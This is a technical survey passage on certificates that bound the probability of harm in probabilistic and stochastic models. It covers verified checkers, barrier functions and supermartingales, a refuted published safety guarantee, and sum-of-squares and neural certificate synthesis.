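A certificate for the smoothed operator is also one for the original, because $\mathcal{B}_\gamma x \le x$ holds exactly when $\mathcal{B}x \le x$ does. Smoothing slows convergence, but it eventually keeps the values moving strictly in one direction, which leaves some room for rounding errors.

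Both remedies increased the number of valid certificates, and combining them with $\gamma = 0.05$ worked best. Smoothing without safe rounding worked best with $\gamma$ around 0.9, where each round moves the values only a tenth of the way toward their newly computed values. The final check uses exact fractions, so it rejects any invalid certificate, and only the time spent on that certificate is lost.

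Producing a certificate usually less than doubled the running time of exact policy iteration, and typically multiplied that of the best variant of interval iteration by 1.5 to 4. Models with up to about $10^5$ states usually took less than a minute, and models with more than $10^7$ states usually exceeded the time limit. The certificates also helped the researchers find and fix bugs in their additions to Storm.

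### The verified checker and what its proof covers

Storm's built-in check is part of the same unverified program, so Chatterjee and colleagues also built an independent checker. They proved in Isabelle that every valid certificate gives a true bound and that the checking algorithm accepts only valid certificates. Isabelle then generated the checker as a Standard ML program that calculates with exact fractions.

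This checker takes a few seconds for models with up to about $10^5$ states and usually less than 30 seconds for those with up to about $10^6$. When exact policy iteration already produces certificates, adding the verified check roughly doubles the total time, and some additional problems run out of time or memory. That is surprisingly slow for one pass over the inequalities. A major bottleneck is parsing the model and the certificate from text files.

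The Isabelle proof also does not cover the parser, the code that exports the files, or the code that builds the MDP from its description in a modelling language. If a bug in Storm dropped the repair action from the machine, the checker would accept limits of 0.002 and 0.02. The certificate would be valid for the model that Storm built, but the machine that the user described can cause harm with probability 0.0054 from Running.

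A newer file format may solve the speed problem. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) presents a binary format that PRISM, Storm and mcsta can all read and write. On 36 benchmark models, Storm loaded these files much faster than it could read its own text format or build the model from a description. mcsta barely has to parse them because their layout matches how it stores models in memory.

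The format can attach a fraction to every state, which is all an upper-bound certificate needs. However, there seems to be no verified checker that reads it yet, and someone would have to prove that the code for reading the binary files is correct. This would be worth doing because tests that Andriushchenko and colleagues ran while developing the format exposed many subtle differences between the tools' import and export code. A malformed file could also create a security hole, so mcsta checks every file strictly before using it.

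Even with a faster format, the size of the model limits checking, because a certificate needs a number for every state. The analysis of the Bluetooth protocol involved more than $10^{10}$ states. At 30 seconds per million states, checking a certificate for that many states would take about three and a half days, even if the certificate fitted into memory. Model checkers can handle such models by using decision diagrams and partial exploration, and Chatterjee and colleagues plan to extend their certificates to both techniques.

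### Several requirements at once

A policy that shuts everything down may be safe but useless, so a developer may want to prove that a single policy keeps the probability of failure below 0.01 and answers every request with probability above 0.9. The second requirement depends on the whole infinite run, because at any moment a request may still be waiting for its answer. Requirements on infinite runs that a finite automaton can track are called $\omega$-regular, and a question that combines several requirements is called multi-objective.

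Baier and colleagues certify the answers to such questions step by step. The model checker first combines the model with automata that track the requirements, and a checker can confirm the combined model state by state. The model checker then finds the maximal end components, those that are not part of a larger one. The system almost surely ends up in one of them, so they determine which long-run requirements it can satisfy. Finally, the model checker merges each component into a single state and solves the remaining reachability problem, which has a Farkas certificate.

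In each component, one state is the hub, and the certificate for the middle step gives every other state two distances, which prove there is a path from it to the hub and a path back. A ranking function over the merged model then proves that no component could be larger. Simple graph searches produce all these numbers. For about 88% of 167 benchmark models, certifying the components added less than 25% to the time it took to find them. In a few cases the time almost doubled or exceeded the limit, often because the model had more than 15 million states.

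Certifying that no end component satisfies several requirements together can be much harder. These certificates may grow exponentially with the number of requirements, and a general way to avoid this is unlikely because the underlying problem is NP-complete. In tests on 165 multi-objective problems, certification at most doubled the running time in many cases but added far more in a few. On 72 ordinary reachability problems, Storm's fixed point certificates were faster to compute. The researchers' tool checks its certificates with exact fractions, but it is a C++ program that has not been proved correct in Isabelle.

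### Games against an opponent

In some world models, an attacker or another person makes some of the choices, possibly in response to what the AI system does. Once the policy is fixed, those choices are the actions of an MDP, and the upper-bound certificate already covers the worst of them. Searching for a policy is a different problem because it involves a game between the system and its opponent.

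*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) extends certificates to these games. The aim is to stay in a safe region with probability at least $\lambda$. The certificate assigns the value 1 to every state outside the region and at most $1-\lambda$ to the starting state. Inside the region, no action of the opponent may increase the expected value. The policy may randomize, but its mixture of actions must not increase the expected value either.

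In their example, a robot travels to a factory by a safe path or by a risky one, on which it gets stuck forever with probability 0.5. The certificate has the value 0.25 where the robot chooses its path, 1 where it is stuck and 0 at the factory. If the robot takes the risky path with probability $p$, the expected next value is $0.5\,p$, which is at most 0.25 when $p \le 0.5$. The certificate therefore proves a success probability of at least 0.75 for every policy that keeps $p \le 0.5$, including policies that depend on the past. The robot can switch between these policies during operation, for example when it is in a hurry, without a new proof.

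Once the robot reaches the factory, it must also keep returning to service the machines, and it may enter a high-radiation area only finitely often. A parity condition expresses such long-run duties by numbering the states and requiring the largest number the robot sees infinitely often to be even. The complete certificate adds a list of actions the robot must never take, actions it may take only finitely often, and groups of actions from which it must keep choosing. Together, the two parts prove that the robot fulfils its duties with probability at least $\lambda$.

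The robot's freedom depends on the numbers in the certificate. If the value in the state where it chooses its path were 0 instead of 0.25, the robot could take only the safe path. If the value were 1 in every state, the robot could do anything, but the certificate would prove only that the probability of success is at least 0.

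## Certificates for continuous models: functions that limit expected growth

A certificate for a finite model lists one number per state. A temperature or a position can take infinitely many values, so a certificate for a continuous model has to be a formula. The usual choice is a barrier function $V$, which gives every state a non-negative number and every state in the harm set at least 1. If $V$ starts small and grows slowly on average, the system is unlikely to reach the harm set soon.

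### The barrier theorem

Take a world model with the policy already built in, a harm set $H$ that includes its own edge, and a constant $c \ge 0$. Suppose that $V \ge 0$ everywhere, that $V \ge 1$ on $H$, and that in every state $x$ outside $H$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(X_{k+1})\mid X_k=x\big]\le V(x)+c \quad\text{(discrete time)},\qquad \mathcal{L}V(x)\le c \quad\text{(continuous time)}.$$

Then, from the starting state $x_0$,

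$$\Pr\big(X_t\in H \text{ for some } t\le T\big)\;\le\; V(x_0)+cT .$$

If the model permits a set of starting states, the largest value of $V$ on that set replaces $V(x_0)$. If the model leaves some choices open, the growth condition must hold for every possible choice. When $c=0$, the discrete condition is the same inequality that a checker tests in a finite model.

The proof in continuous time has three steps:

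1. The generator $\mathcal{L}$ gives the expected rate at which $V$ changes. By assumption, this rate is at most $c$ everywhere outside the harm set.
2. Let $\tau$ be the moment of first entry into $H$ or the time $T$, whichever comes first. Before $\tau$ the system is outside $H$, so the limit on growth applies the whole way. Dynkin's formula gives
$$\mathbb{E}\,V(X_\tau)=V(x_0)+\mathbb{E}\int_0^{\tau}\mathcal{L}V(X_s)\,ds\;\le\;V(x_0)+cT .$$
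3. If harm occurs by time $T$, then $V(X_\tau)\ge 1$, and otherwise $V(X_\tau)\ge 0$. The average of $V(X_\tau)$ is therefore at least the probability of harm. This last step is Markov's inequality.

In discrete time, a sum over the steps replaces the integral. If the region outside $H$ is unbounded, we also stop the process when it leaves a large ball. The bound is the same for every ball, so it still holds as the ball grows.

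The theorem fails if $V$ can take negative values. For example, suppose the state follows Brownian motion starting at 0, and harm occurs at 1 and above. The function $V(x)=x$ starts at 0, equals 1 at the edge of the harm set and has no expected growth, so without the nonnegativity condition the theorem would give a harm probability of zero. But Brownian motion is certain to reach 1 eventually.

In continuous time, $V$ must also have two continuous derivatives. Suppose harm begins at distance 1 on either side and $V(x)=|x|$. This function is non-negative, and its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink at $x=0$, where it does not exist. All the growth happens at the kink, so a check that skips this point finds no growth and again gives a harm probability of zero. Many neural networks compute piecewise linear functions with kinks, so this mistake is easy to make when training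 a network to serve as $V$ for an SDE.

### Bounds without a time limit

If $c=0$, the bound is $V(x_0)$ for every $T$, so it also limits the probability that harm ever occurs. In this case $V(X_t)$ is a non-negative supermartingale until harm occurs, and the bound follows from Ville's inequality: a non-negative supermartingale that starts at $v$ has probability at most $v$ of ever reaching 1.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, use a gambler as their example. The gambler wins one coin with probability 0.51 and loses one with probability 0.49 in each round, and is ruined at zero coins. Take $V(x)=(49/51)^x$, which equals 1 at ruin. Its expected value after one round is

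$$0.51\left(\tfrac{49}{51}\right)^{x+1}+0.49\left(\tfrac{49}{51}\right)^{x-1}=(0.49+0.51)\left(\tfrac{49}{51}\right)^{x}=V(x),$$

so $c=0$. A gambler with 10 coins is ruined with probability at most 0.67, and one with 500 coins with probability at most $2\times10^{-9}$, however long the game lasts.

Harold Kushner developed bounds of this type for control systems in the 1960s. His *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability* (1974) gives a short introduction to the discrete-time theory. In *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007), Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas turned the idea into a verification method for continuous and hybrid systems and coined the term "barrier certificate". Their method for SDEs covers an unlimited time horizon and relies on Ville's inequality. Later researchers allowed the certificate's expected value to grow. In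 *Quantitative Verification of Finite-Time Constrained Occupation Measures for Continuous-time Stochastic Systems* (2026), Xue and Ong trace this change through work on c-martingales, which began in discrete time.

The growth term is needed for systems like the heated room, where harm is certain in the long run.

### One system and five certificates

Consider a quantity that a steady force pulls towards 0 while noise pushes it about:

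$$dX=-X\,dt+0.3\,dW,\qquad X_0=0,$$

with harm at $|X|\ge 3$. In the long run $X$ has a standard deviation of about 0.21, so harm is 14 standard deviations away. For this model

$$\mathcal{L}V=-x\,V'(x)+0.045\,V''(x).$$

The simplest candidate is $V=x^2/9$. Its expected growth rate is $0.01-\tfrac{2}{9}x^2$, which is never more than 0.01. Since $V(0)=0$, the probability of harm by time $T$ is at most $0.01\,T$. At $T=100$ this bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

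Now take $V=e^{a(x^2-9)}$ with $a=1/0.18$. This function also equals 1 at the edge of the harm set, and

$$\mathcal{L}V=\left(\tfrac12-a x^2\right)e^{a(x^2-9)} .$$

The right-hand side is largest at $x=0$, where it is $\tfrac12 e^{-50}$. The starting value is $e^{-50}$, so the bound is $e^{-50}(1+T/2)$, or about $10^{-20}$ at $T=100$.

The same calculation works for other powers and other values of $a$:

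| $V$ | Growth limit $c$ | Bound at $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(x/3)^2$ | 0.01 | 1 |
| $(x/3)^4$ | $2.3\times10^{-4}$ | 0.023 |
| $(x/3)^{20}$ | $4.6\times10^{-11}$ | $4.6\times10^{-9}$ |
| $e^{a(x^2-9)}$ with $a=1/0.18$ | $9.6\times10^{-23}$ | $10^{-20}$ |
| $e^{a(x^2-9)}$ with $a=10.4$ | $1.6\times10^{-39}$ | $1.6\times10^{-37}$ |

The true probability is about $4\times10^{-41}$. Markov's inequality bounds it by the average of $V$ divided by the value of $V$ at the edge of the harm set. The square is about 0.005 at a typical, harmless position, and such positions contribute almost all of its average. The exponential is negligible at those positions and rises to 1 only near the edge.

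Suppose an engineer needs to prove that the probability of harm in this system is below one in a million. The true probability is more than 30 orders of magnitude below that limit, yet a program that searches only among quadratic functions will fail to find a proof. As with the heated room, the failure comes from the form of the certificate. *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) makes a similar comparison in its account of earlier work, where polynomial barriers came first and Steinhardt and Tedrake later obtained sharper bounds with exponential barriers, which are harder to compute.

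### Certificates that change with time

A barrier function can also depend on the time. Let $V(x,t)$ be non-negative, and at least 1 on the harm set at all times up to $T$. If outside the harm set

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\mathcal{L}V\le 0,$$

then $V(X_t,t)$ is a supermartingale until harm occurs, and the probability of harm by time $T$ is at most $V(x_0,0)$. The barrier theorem is the special case $V(x)+c\,(T-t)$, in which the certificate starts with an allowance of $cT$ and uses it up at a constant rate. A more flexible function can spend the allowance where and when the danger arises.

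Ghanbarpour and colleagues study functions that satisfy $\mathcal{L}V\le\lambda(t)\,V$, where $\lambda$ is never positive, so the expected value of $V$ shrinks in proportion to its size. One of their examples is $dX=-0.5X\,dt-0.2X\,dW$, where the noise weakens as $X$ approaches 0. For $V=x^2/9$ this gives $\mathcal{L}V=-0.96\,V$. If harm again begins at 3 and the system starts at 0.3, the expected value starts at 0.01 and falls like $e^{-0.96t}$. The chance of being in the harm set at $t=5$ is therefore below $10^{-4}$.

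The target statement concerns harm at any time. The decay doesn't improve the 0.01 bound on that probability, because harm may come early. A better choice of function gives a tighter bound. For $V=(x/3)^{26}$, the effects of the pull and the noise cancel, so $\mathcal{L}V=0$ and the probability of ever reaching 3 is at most $10^{-26}$, which is also its exact value.

Sometimes harm depends on total exposure, such as the hours a machine spends above a certain temperature. Xue and Ong bound the probability that a system spends at least time $K$ in a region during a period of length $T$, where the count stops if the system leaves a larger permitted set. Their function $v$ is at least 1 in the region. Its expected growth is at most $\beta-\lambda v$ inside the region and at most $\beta$ elsewhere, with a further condition at the edge of the permitted set. The bound is

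$$e^{-\lambda K}\left(v(x_0)+\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\big(e^{\lambda T}-1\big)\right).$$

The proof follows that of the barrier theorem, except that it multiplies $v$ by a factor that grows exponentially with the time already spent in the region. For $\beta=0$, the bound falls exponentially with $K$.

### Reaching a goal while avoiding harm

A reach-avoid certificate gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target before entering the harm set. For example, it can prove that a delivery robot has at least a given probability of completing its delivery safely.

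One version changes a single condition of the barrier theorem. The expected value of $V$ must fall by at least a fixed amount $\delta$ per step until the system reaches the target or a state where $V\ge1$. Because $V$ is non-negative, it can't fall on average forever, so the system almost surely reaches one or the other, within $V(x_0)/\delta$ steps on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it reaches a state where $V\ge1$ first is at most $V(x_0)$. The robot therefore reaches its target safely with probability at least $1-V(x_0)$.

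Abate and colleagues split the work between two functions. The first, $V_0$, limits the probability of leaving a region, and the second falls by a fixed amount per step inside the region until the system reaches the target. This can be used to prove that harm is likely, by making harm the target. For the gambler with 10 coins, take the region below $y$ coins and

$$V_0(x)=\frac{1-(49/51)^x}{1-(49/51)^y}.$$

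The second function is $y-x$, the distance to the top of the region. It falls by 0.02 coins per round on average, which proves that the gambler doesn't stay strictly between 0 and $y$ forever. With $y=50$, the probability of ruin is at least 0.62, and with $y=100$ it is at least 0.66. The earlier certificate gave an upper bound of 0.67, so the upper and lower bounds differ by only about 0.01.

Reach-avoid certificates for a fixed number of steps can use the number of steps left. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, look for a function $R(x,i)$ that lies below the probability of success with $i$ steps left. With no steps left, this probability is 1 on the target and 0 everywhere else, and a continuous function cannot follow such a jump. They therefore allow $R$ to be too high by an amount $\alpha_i$ when $i$ steps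 remain, and add a tolerance $\beta_i$ to the inequality that connects $i$ steps with $i-1$. If $R(x,N)\ge\gamma$ for every starting state, the probability of success within $N$ steps is at least

$$\gamma-\alpha_N-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i .$$

The other $\alpha_i$ cancel in the proof, so the function may be inaccurate near the deadline at no cost to the final bound.

### Duties that never end

The requirement that a robot return to its charging station again and again is $\omega$-regular, so a finite automaton can track it. In 2025, two teams published certificates that bound the probability of meeting such requirements in discrete-time models with infinitely many states. Each team describes its certificate as the first.

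Abate and colleagues start with requirements that do not depend on any finite beginning of the run. For example, deleting the first thousand steps does not affect whether a run "visits the station infinitely often". The certificate consists of a region that the system leaves with probability at most $\delta$, and a proof that a run that stays in the region meets the requirement with probability 1. The requirement then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The barrier theorem with $c=0$ gives the bound on leaving the region, and certificates for the second part already existed. The method covers all $\omega$-regular requirements by adding the automaton's state to the model's state.

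*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) also combines the model with an automaton, then proves that the system visits the automaton's accepting states infinitely often with at least the required probability. In the paper's running example, a walker starts between 2 and 3 and takes steps drawn uniformly from $-2$ to $1$. It stops for good if it goes beyond 100. It is required to be at or below 0 infinitely often.

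The walker can fail only by passing 100, and a short certificate shows how unlikely that is. Take $V(x)=e^{1.54(x-100)}$. One step multiplies its expected value by

$$\frac{e^{1.54}-e^{-3.08}}{3\times1.54}\approx0.9997,$$

so $V$ is a supermartingale, and the walker ever passes 100 with probability below $10^{-64}$. A walker who does not pass 100 moves left by half a unit per step on average and so is at or below 0 infinitely often with probability 1.

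### When a certificate must exist

In discrete time, every true bound has a certificate of some form, because the harm probability itself, as a function of the state and the number of steps left, satisfies all the conditions. However, this function may have no usable formula.

Abate and colleagues prove a similar result for requirements on infinite runs. The probability of meeting the requirement from the current state tends to 1 along runs that meet it and to 0 along runs that do not. The states where this probability is above a small threshold therefore form a suitable region. Lowering the threshold brings the certified bound arbitrarily close to the true probability. With finitely many states, the bound can be exact, because the threshold can be set below every positive value of the probability.

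Continuous time is harder because $V$ needs derivatives, and the harm probability may not be smooth enough. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, proves that a time-dependent certificate exists under four conditions:

- The safe set is bounded and open, with a smooth boundary (slightly smoother than twice differentiable). The set of starting states is a closed part of it.
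- The drift and the noise strength satisfy a local Lipschitz condition.
- The noise acts in every direction, with at least some minimum strength throughout the safe set. Mathematicians call this uniform ellipticity.
- The harm probability is strictly below $\varepsilon$ from every starting state.

The certificate can then be a polynomial. The proof starts from the probability $p(x,t)$ of leaving the safe set within time $t$, which solves the partial differential equation $\partial p/\partial t=\mathcal{L}p$. This function almost works as a certificate, but at $t=0$ it jumps from 0 inside the safe set to 1 on the boundary. Xue therefore uses $p(x,t+\delta)+\delta e^{\alpha t}$ with a small $\delta$. The time shift removes the jump, and the added term makes every inequality strict, so a polynomial that is close enough to this function in both value and derivatives still satisfies the inequalities.

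One of Xue's examples is Brownian motion that starts within 0.1 of the origin and must stay between $-1$ and $1$ for one unit of time. The exact harm probability is at most 0.634, so a polynomial certificate exists for every threshold above that. Using $x^2$ as the certificate, with a constant limit on its expected growth, only gives a bound above 1.

The system with the pull towards 0 also meets all four conditions, so polynomials can in principle prove any limit above $4\times10^{-41}$ at $T=100$. But the theorem does not give the degree required. In practice, one raises the degree until a certificate appears, and if the claim is false, the search never ends. For very small limits, the polynomial also has to approximate the harm probability with an error smaller than the limit, which may take a very high degree.

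Uniform ellipticity excludes many models of physical equipment. When wind pushes a vehicle, for example, the noise acts directly on its speed but not on its position, so the theorem does not apply, although a certificate may still exist. Corners in the safe set matter less, because an engineer can replace a box with a slightly smaller set that has rounded corners. An upper bound on the probability of leaving the smaller set also holds for the box.

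*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) gives a matching result for reaching a target without a time limit. It assigns success a value that decays exponentially with the time taken, so a path that never succeeds has value zero. The expected value is a lower bound on the probability of success and approaches that probability as the decay rate goes to zero. Under similar assumptions about smoothness and noise, a polynomial certificate exists whenever the probability of success is strictly above the required level.

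### A published guarantee that was false

All these certificates depend on a soundness theorem, which shows that a few inequalities imply a bound on probability. If that theorem is false, as has happened in the literature, a checker can verify every inequality and still accept a false bound.

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) offered two ways to keep a controlled SDE safe and claimed that both guarantee safety with probability 1. One of them, the zero control barrier function, uses a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The controller must choose its action so that

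$$\mathcal{L}h(x)\ge -h(x)$$

wherever $h$ is positive. Near the edge $h$ is almost zero, so its expected value may hardly fall there. Without noise this rule does keep a system safe. It is also attractive in practice because it does not demand unlimited force from the controller.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the claim using Brownian motion without control, the safe set $x\ge0$, and $h(x)=x$. The generator gives $\mathcal{L}h=0$, which is at least $-x$ for every positive $x$, so the condition holds. The claim then implies that Brownian motion never becomes negative. But from a start at 1, it does so with probability 32% within one unit of time and 92% within a hundred.

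The error is in an induction. The original proof divides time at the moments when $h$ crosses a level $\theta$ upwards or downwards, and shows that the inequality continues to hold over each interval between crossings. This proves the result for all time only if the intervals cover all time. But a Brownian path that reaches a level crosses it infinitely often immediately afterwards. The intervals after the first therefore all shrink to a single instant, and the proof does not cover any time after it.

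So and colleagues list five later works that used the guarantee. They also re-examined the other construction, the reciprocal control barrier function, whose original proof used the same induction. This construction uses a function $B$ that tends to infinity at the edge of the safe set and has limited expected growth. They found that its guarantee is true and gave a new proof based on a version of Itô's formula for functions with a kink.

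If the safe set is bounded, the barrier theorem gives a shorter proof. Let $c$ be the limit on the growth of $B$. For a large number $K$, applying the theorem to $V=B/K$ shows that the probability that $B$ reaches $K$ by time $T$ is at most $(B(x_0)+cT)/K$. On any path that leaves the safe set, $B$ must pass every level $K$. Since the bound tends to zero as $K$ grows, the probability of leaving by time $T$ is zero.

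For this guarantee, the corrected condition with $B=1/h$ requires the controller to push $h$ upwards at a rate of roughly $s^2/h$ near the edge, where $s$ is the strength of the noise in $h$. If the noise does not fade out there, the push must grow without limit, which no motor or heater can supply. Even a push that grows without limit can be too weak. A push proportional to $1/\sqrt{h}$ leaves a positive probability of harm, whereas $s^2/(2h)$ is enough to prevent harm, as shown by So and colleagues.

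The refutation's lemma on these pushes also states, incorrectly, that $h$ stays above some positive value for all time. With constant noise of strength 1 and a push of exactly $1/(2h)$, $h$ behaves like the distance of a two-dimensional Brownian motion from the origin, which never reaches zero but comes arbitrarily close. The error contradicts another theorem in the same paper's appendix, but it does not affect the conclusion about safety.

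A proof assistant would have prevented both errors. Completing the induction in Lean would have required a proof that every moment lies in one of the intervals, and that claim would have remained unproved. The barrier theorem is a good candidate for formalizing in Lean because a single machine-checked proof would support every certificate that meets the theorem's conditions. Lean's library already contains the theory needed for the discrete-time version, but the continuous-time version still needs Dynkin's formula at an exit time.

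## Finding a barrier function and proving its inequalities everywhere

The barrier theorem applies to any function $V$ that meets its conditions, regardless of how it was found. The work is in finding a candidate and proving that it satisfies the inequalities at infinitely many states. Testing a million sampled states does not prove this, because an inequality may fail at a state that wasn't sampled.

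### Sums of squares

A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials can't be negative anywhere. Take again the quantity that follows $dX=-X\,dt+0.3\,dW$, with harm at $|X|\ge3$, and the function $V=(x/3)^4$. Its expected growth rate is $\mathcal{L}V=(0.54x^2-4x^4)/81$, and the identity

$$81\,(0.000225-\mathcal{L}V)=4x^4-0.54x^2+0.018225=(2x^2-0.135)^2$$

proves that this rate is at most 0.000225 for every $x$. The condition $V\ge1$ only has to hold where $x^2\ge9$, so its proof uses a multiplier:

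$$V-1=\Big(\big(\tfrac{x}{9}\big)^2+\big(\tfrac13\big)^2\Big)\,(x^2-9).$$

The multiplier in the large brackets is a sum of squares, so the product is non-negative wherever $x^2\ge9$.

To find such identities, a program writes the polynomial as $z^{\mathsf T}Qz$, where $z=(1,x,x^2)$ and $Q$ is a symmetric matrix. For the growth condition with limit $c$, the matrix is

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}81c&0&-a\\0&2a-0.54&0\\-a&0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

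The number $a$ is free because $x\cdot x$ and $1\cdot x^2$ are the same term. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some choice of $a$ makes $Q$ positive semidefinite, meaning $z^{\mathsf T}Qz\ge0$ for every vector $z$. Here this requires $a\ge0.27$ and $a^2\le324c$. A semidefinite program optimises a linear objective over positive semidefinite matrices. The user supplies a polynomial model and policy, polynomials that describe the sets, and a maximum degree. The solver looks for the coefficients of $V$, the multipliers and the limit $c$ that give the smallest bound $V(x_0)+cT$.

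If the solver finds nothing, the harm bound may still be true. The degree chosen for the polynomials may be too low, or an inequality may hold even though its polynomial is not a sum of squares, as with Motzkin's polynomial $x^4y^2+x^2y^4-3x^2y^2+1$, which is never negative. A neural network policy is rarely a polynomial, so an engineer would first have to approximate it with one and bound the error.

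The programs also grow quickly. For a polynomial of degree $2k$ in $n$ variables, $Q$ has $\binom{n+k}{k}$ rows. At degree 24, it has 91 rows for two variables, 455 for three and 18,564 for six. Mazouz and colleagues estimate that computing time grows with the cube of the number of rows, so going from three variables to six would multiply it by about 68,000.

Their reach-avoid certificates for discrete-time models show how much the form of the polynomial matters. For an aircraft model with three variables, a single polynomial for all times proves nothing at degree 20, but at degree 24 it proves a success probability of at least 0.90 in seven minutes. Using a separate polynomial of degree 6 for each of ten steps proves at least 0.98 in 69 seconds. For a harder model, of the temperature in three rooms, the best bound is 0.79 after 100 minutes, while simulation gives 0.82.

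The inequalities must cover every state that the noise can reach. In one of the paper's small benchmarks, the state follows $x_{k+1}=0.75x_k+w_k$ with normally distributed noise, and must reach $[0.7, 1]$ while avoiding $[3, 3.3]$. From 1.05, the next state is 0.79 on average, so the noise can easily push it past the target to below 0.7. The reported lower bound of 0.98 for ten steps is too high unless a jump past the target counts as reaching it.

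### Rounding to an exact proof

Semidefinite solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so their answers satisfy the conditions only approximately. In the example above, the smallest limit, $c=0.000225$, allows only $a=0.27$. If the solver returns 0.26999999, the middle entry of $Q$ is $-2\times10^{-8}$, so $Q$ is not positive semidefinite and no longer proves the inequality.

Accepting a bound slightly weaker than the best one solves this problem. With $c=0.00023$, $a$ can be anywhere between 0.27 and about 0.27298. A program can round the solver's answer to 0.271, compute the other entries from it as fractions so that the identity holds exactly, and confirm in exact arithmetic that $Q$ is positive semidefinite. The harm bound at $T=100$ rises only from 0.0225 to 0.023.

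Rounding fails when the conditions leave no room for numerical error. Without the allowances $\alpha_i$ from the previous section, the reach-avoid certificates of Mazouz and colleagues would have to be exactly 0 on the harm set, and any error would violate this condition. Very small harm limits cause a similar problem, because the errors of a solver accurate to about $10^{-8}$ can be larger than a limit of one in a billion.

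### Neural networks as certificates

A neural network can approximate shapes that would need a polynomial of very high degree, and it does not require the model or policy to be polynomial. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) introduced the first method that proves reach-avoid probabilities over an unlimited horizon for general discrete-time systems with Lipschitz dynamics. The method represents the certificate as a neural network, and can train a policy from scratch or repair one that fails. They tested it on three reinforcement learning tasks.

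Training alone proves nothing, so methods of this type alternate between a learner and a verifier:

1. The learner samples states, adds up how far the network violates each condition, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total.
2. The verifier divides the state space into cells and tries to prove the conditions on each whole cell.
3. If a cell fails, the verifier splits it or returns a counterexample, which the learner adds to its training data.
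4. The loop ends when every cell passes or the time runs out.

One way to cover a whole cell is to test its centre and use a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, require that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(\text{next state from the centre})\big]<V_{\min}-\tau K,\qquad K=L_V\,L_f\,(L_\pi+1),$$

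where $V_{\min}$ is a lower bound on $V$ in the cell and $\tau$ is the cell's size. Moving from the centre to another point of the cell changes both the state and the policy's action. The next state therefore shifts by at most $L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$, and its value by at most $L_V$ times as much. The verifier also divides the noise into cells and uses the largest possible value of $V$ in each, so that it never underestimates the expectation.

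The verifier can also use interval bounds, putting a whole interval into the formula and computing a range that must contain every result. This range is often too wide. Suppose the verifier has to prove $0.54x^2-4x^4\le0.02$, which is the growth condition from before with a little slack. On the cell from 0.2 to 0.3, the first term is at most 0.0486 and the second is at least 0.0064, so the computed upper bound is 0.0422. The true maximum is only 0.0182. The computed bound is higher because interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, even though both contain the same $x$. Cells of width 0.005 all pass, but covering the range from −3 to 3 takes 1,200 of them. A grid this fine in two dimensions would have 1.44 million cells. Branch and bound reduces the number by splitting only the cells that fail.

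### Continuous time

For an SDE, the verifier must check an inequality on the generator, which contains first and second derivatives of $V$. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024) use networks with smooth activation functions, so that both derivatives exist, and bound the generator with intervals. They found that these bounds are much looser than the bounds on $V$ itself, so their verifier often has to split cells.

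Certifying an inverted pendulum with a neural controller took about three rounds of verification at 15 seconds each. Certifying geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise is proportional to the state, took about eleven rounds at 21 seconds each. Both systems have two state variables.

The certificates are also meant to prove that, after reaching the target safely, the system stays there forever with a certain probability. This can't be true of the pendulum, because its noise has constant strength and will eventually push it out of the target, just as the heated room eventually leaves its permitted range. The certificate limits the probability that the pendulum goes from a small inner region to the edge of the target before returning to that region, but the theorem treats this as the probability of ever leaving the target. Each return gives the pendulum another chance to leave. The paper's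 assumptions require the noise to vanish at the equilibrium, which excludes its own pendulum example. The proof that the pendulum reaches the target safely does not depend on this assumption.

### Very high probabilities

Badings and colleagues explain why a proof becomes harder as the required probability of success, $\rho$, rises. They start from a certificate $V$ that is at most 1 on the starting states and at least $1/(1-\rho)$ on the harm set. For $\rho=0.999999$, the second bound is a million. If the two sets are one unit apart, the Lipschitz constant of $V$ is then at least 999,999, so the cells must be tiny. Dividing $V$ by a million does not help, because the expected decrease that the verifier must detect shrinks by the same factor.

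They therefore train a network for the logarithm, $U=\ln V$, which only has to climb from 0 to 13.8. The condition on expected growth becomes

$$\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{U(\text{next state})}\big]\le U(x)-\epsilon$$

for some fixed $\epsilon>0$. This is stricter than asking $U$ itself to fall on average, but in their tests the smaller climb mattered more. Together with tighter estimates of the networks' Lipschitz constants, it let them prove success probabilities of up to 99.9999%. The exponential barriers in the previous section worked well for a similar reason, since the logarithm of $e^{a(x^2-9)}$ is a simple quadratic.

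Neural certificates can therefore prove a limit of one in a million, at least in discrete time. However, a reach-avoid proof only covers harm before the system reaches its target. If the system keeps running afterwards, it needs another proof.

### Training directly on the bounds

A network that does well on sampled states may still fail the verifier many times. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), by Kong, Escobar and colleagues, combines training and verification for SDEs. The training loss adds up the worst possible violation in each cell, computed from interval bounds. A loss of zero proves that every condition holds in every cell. The program regularly splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbours that pass easily.

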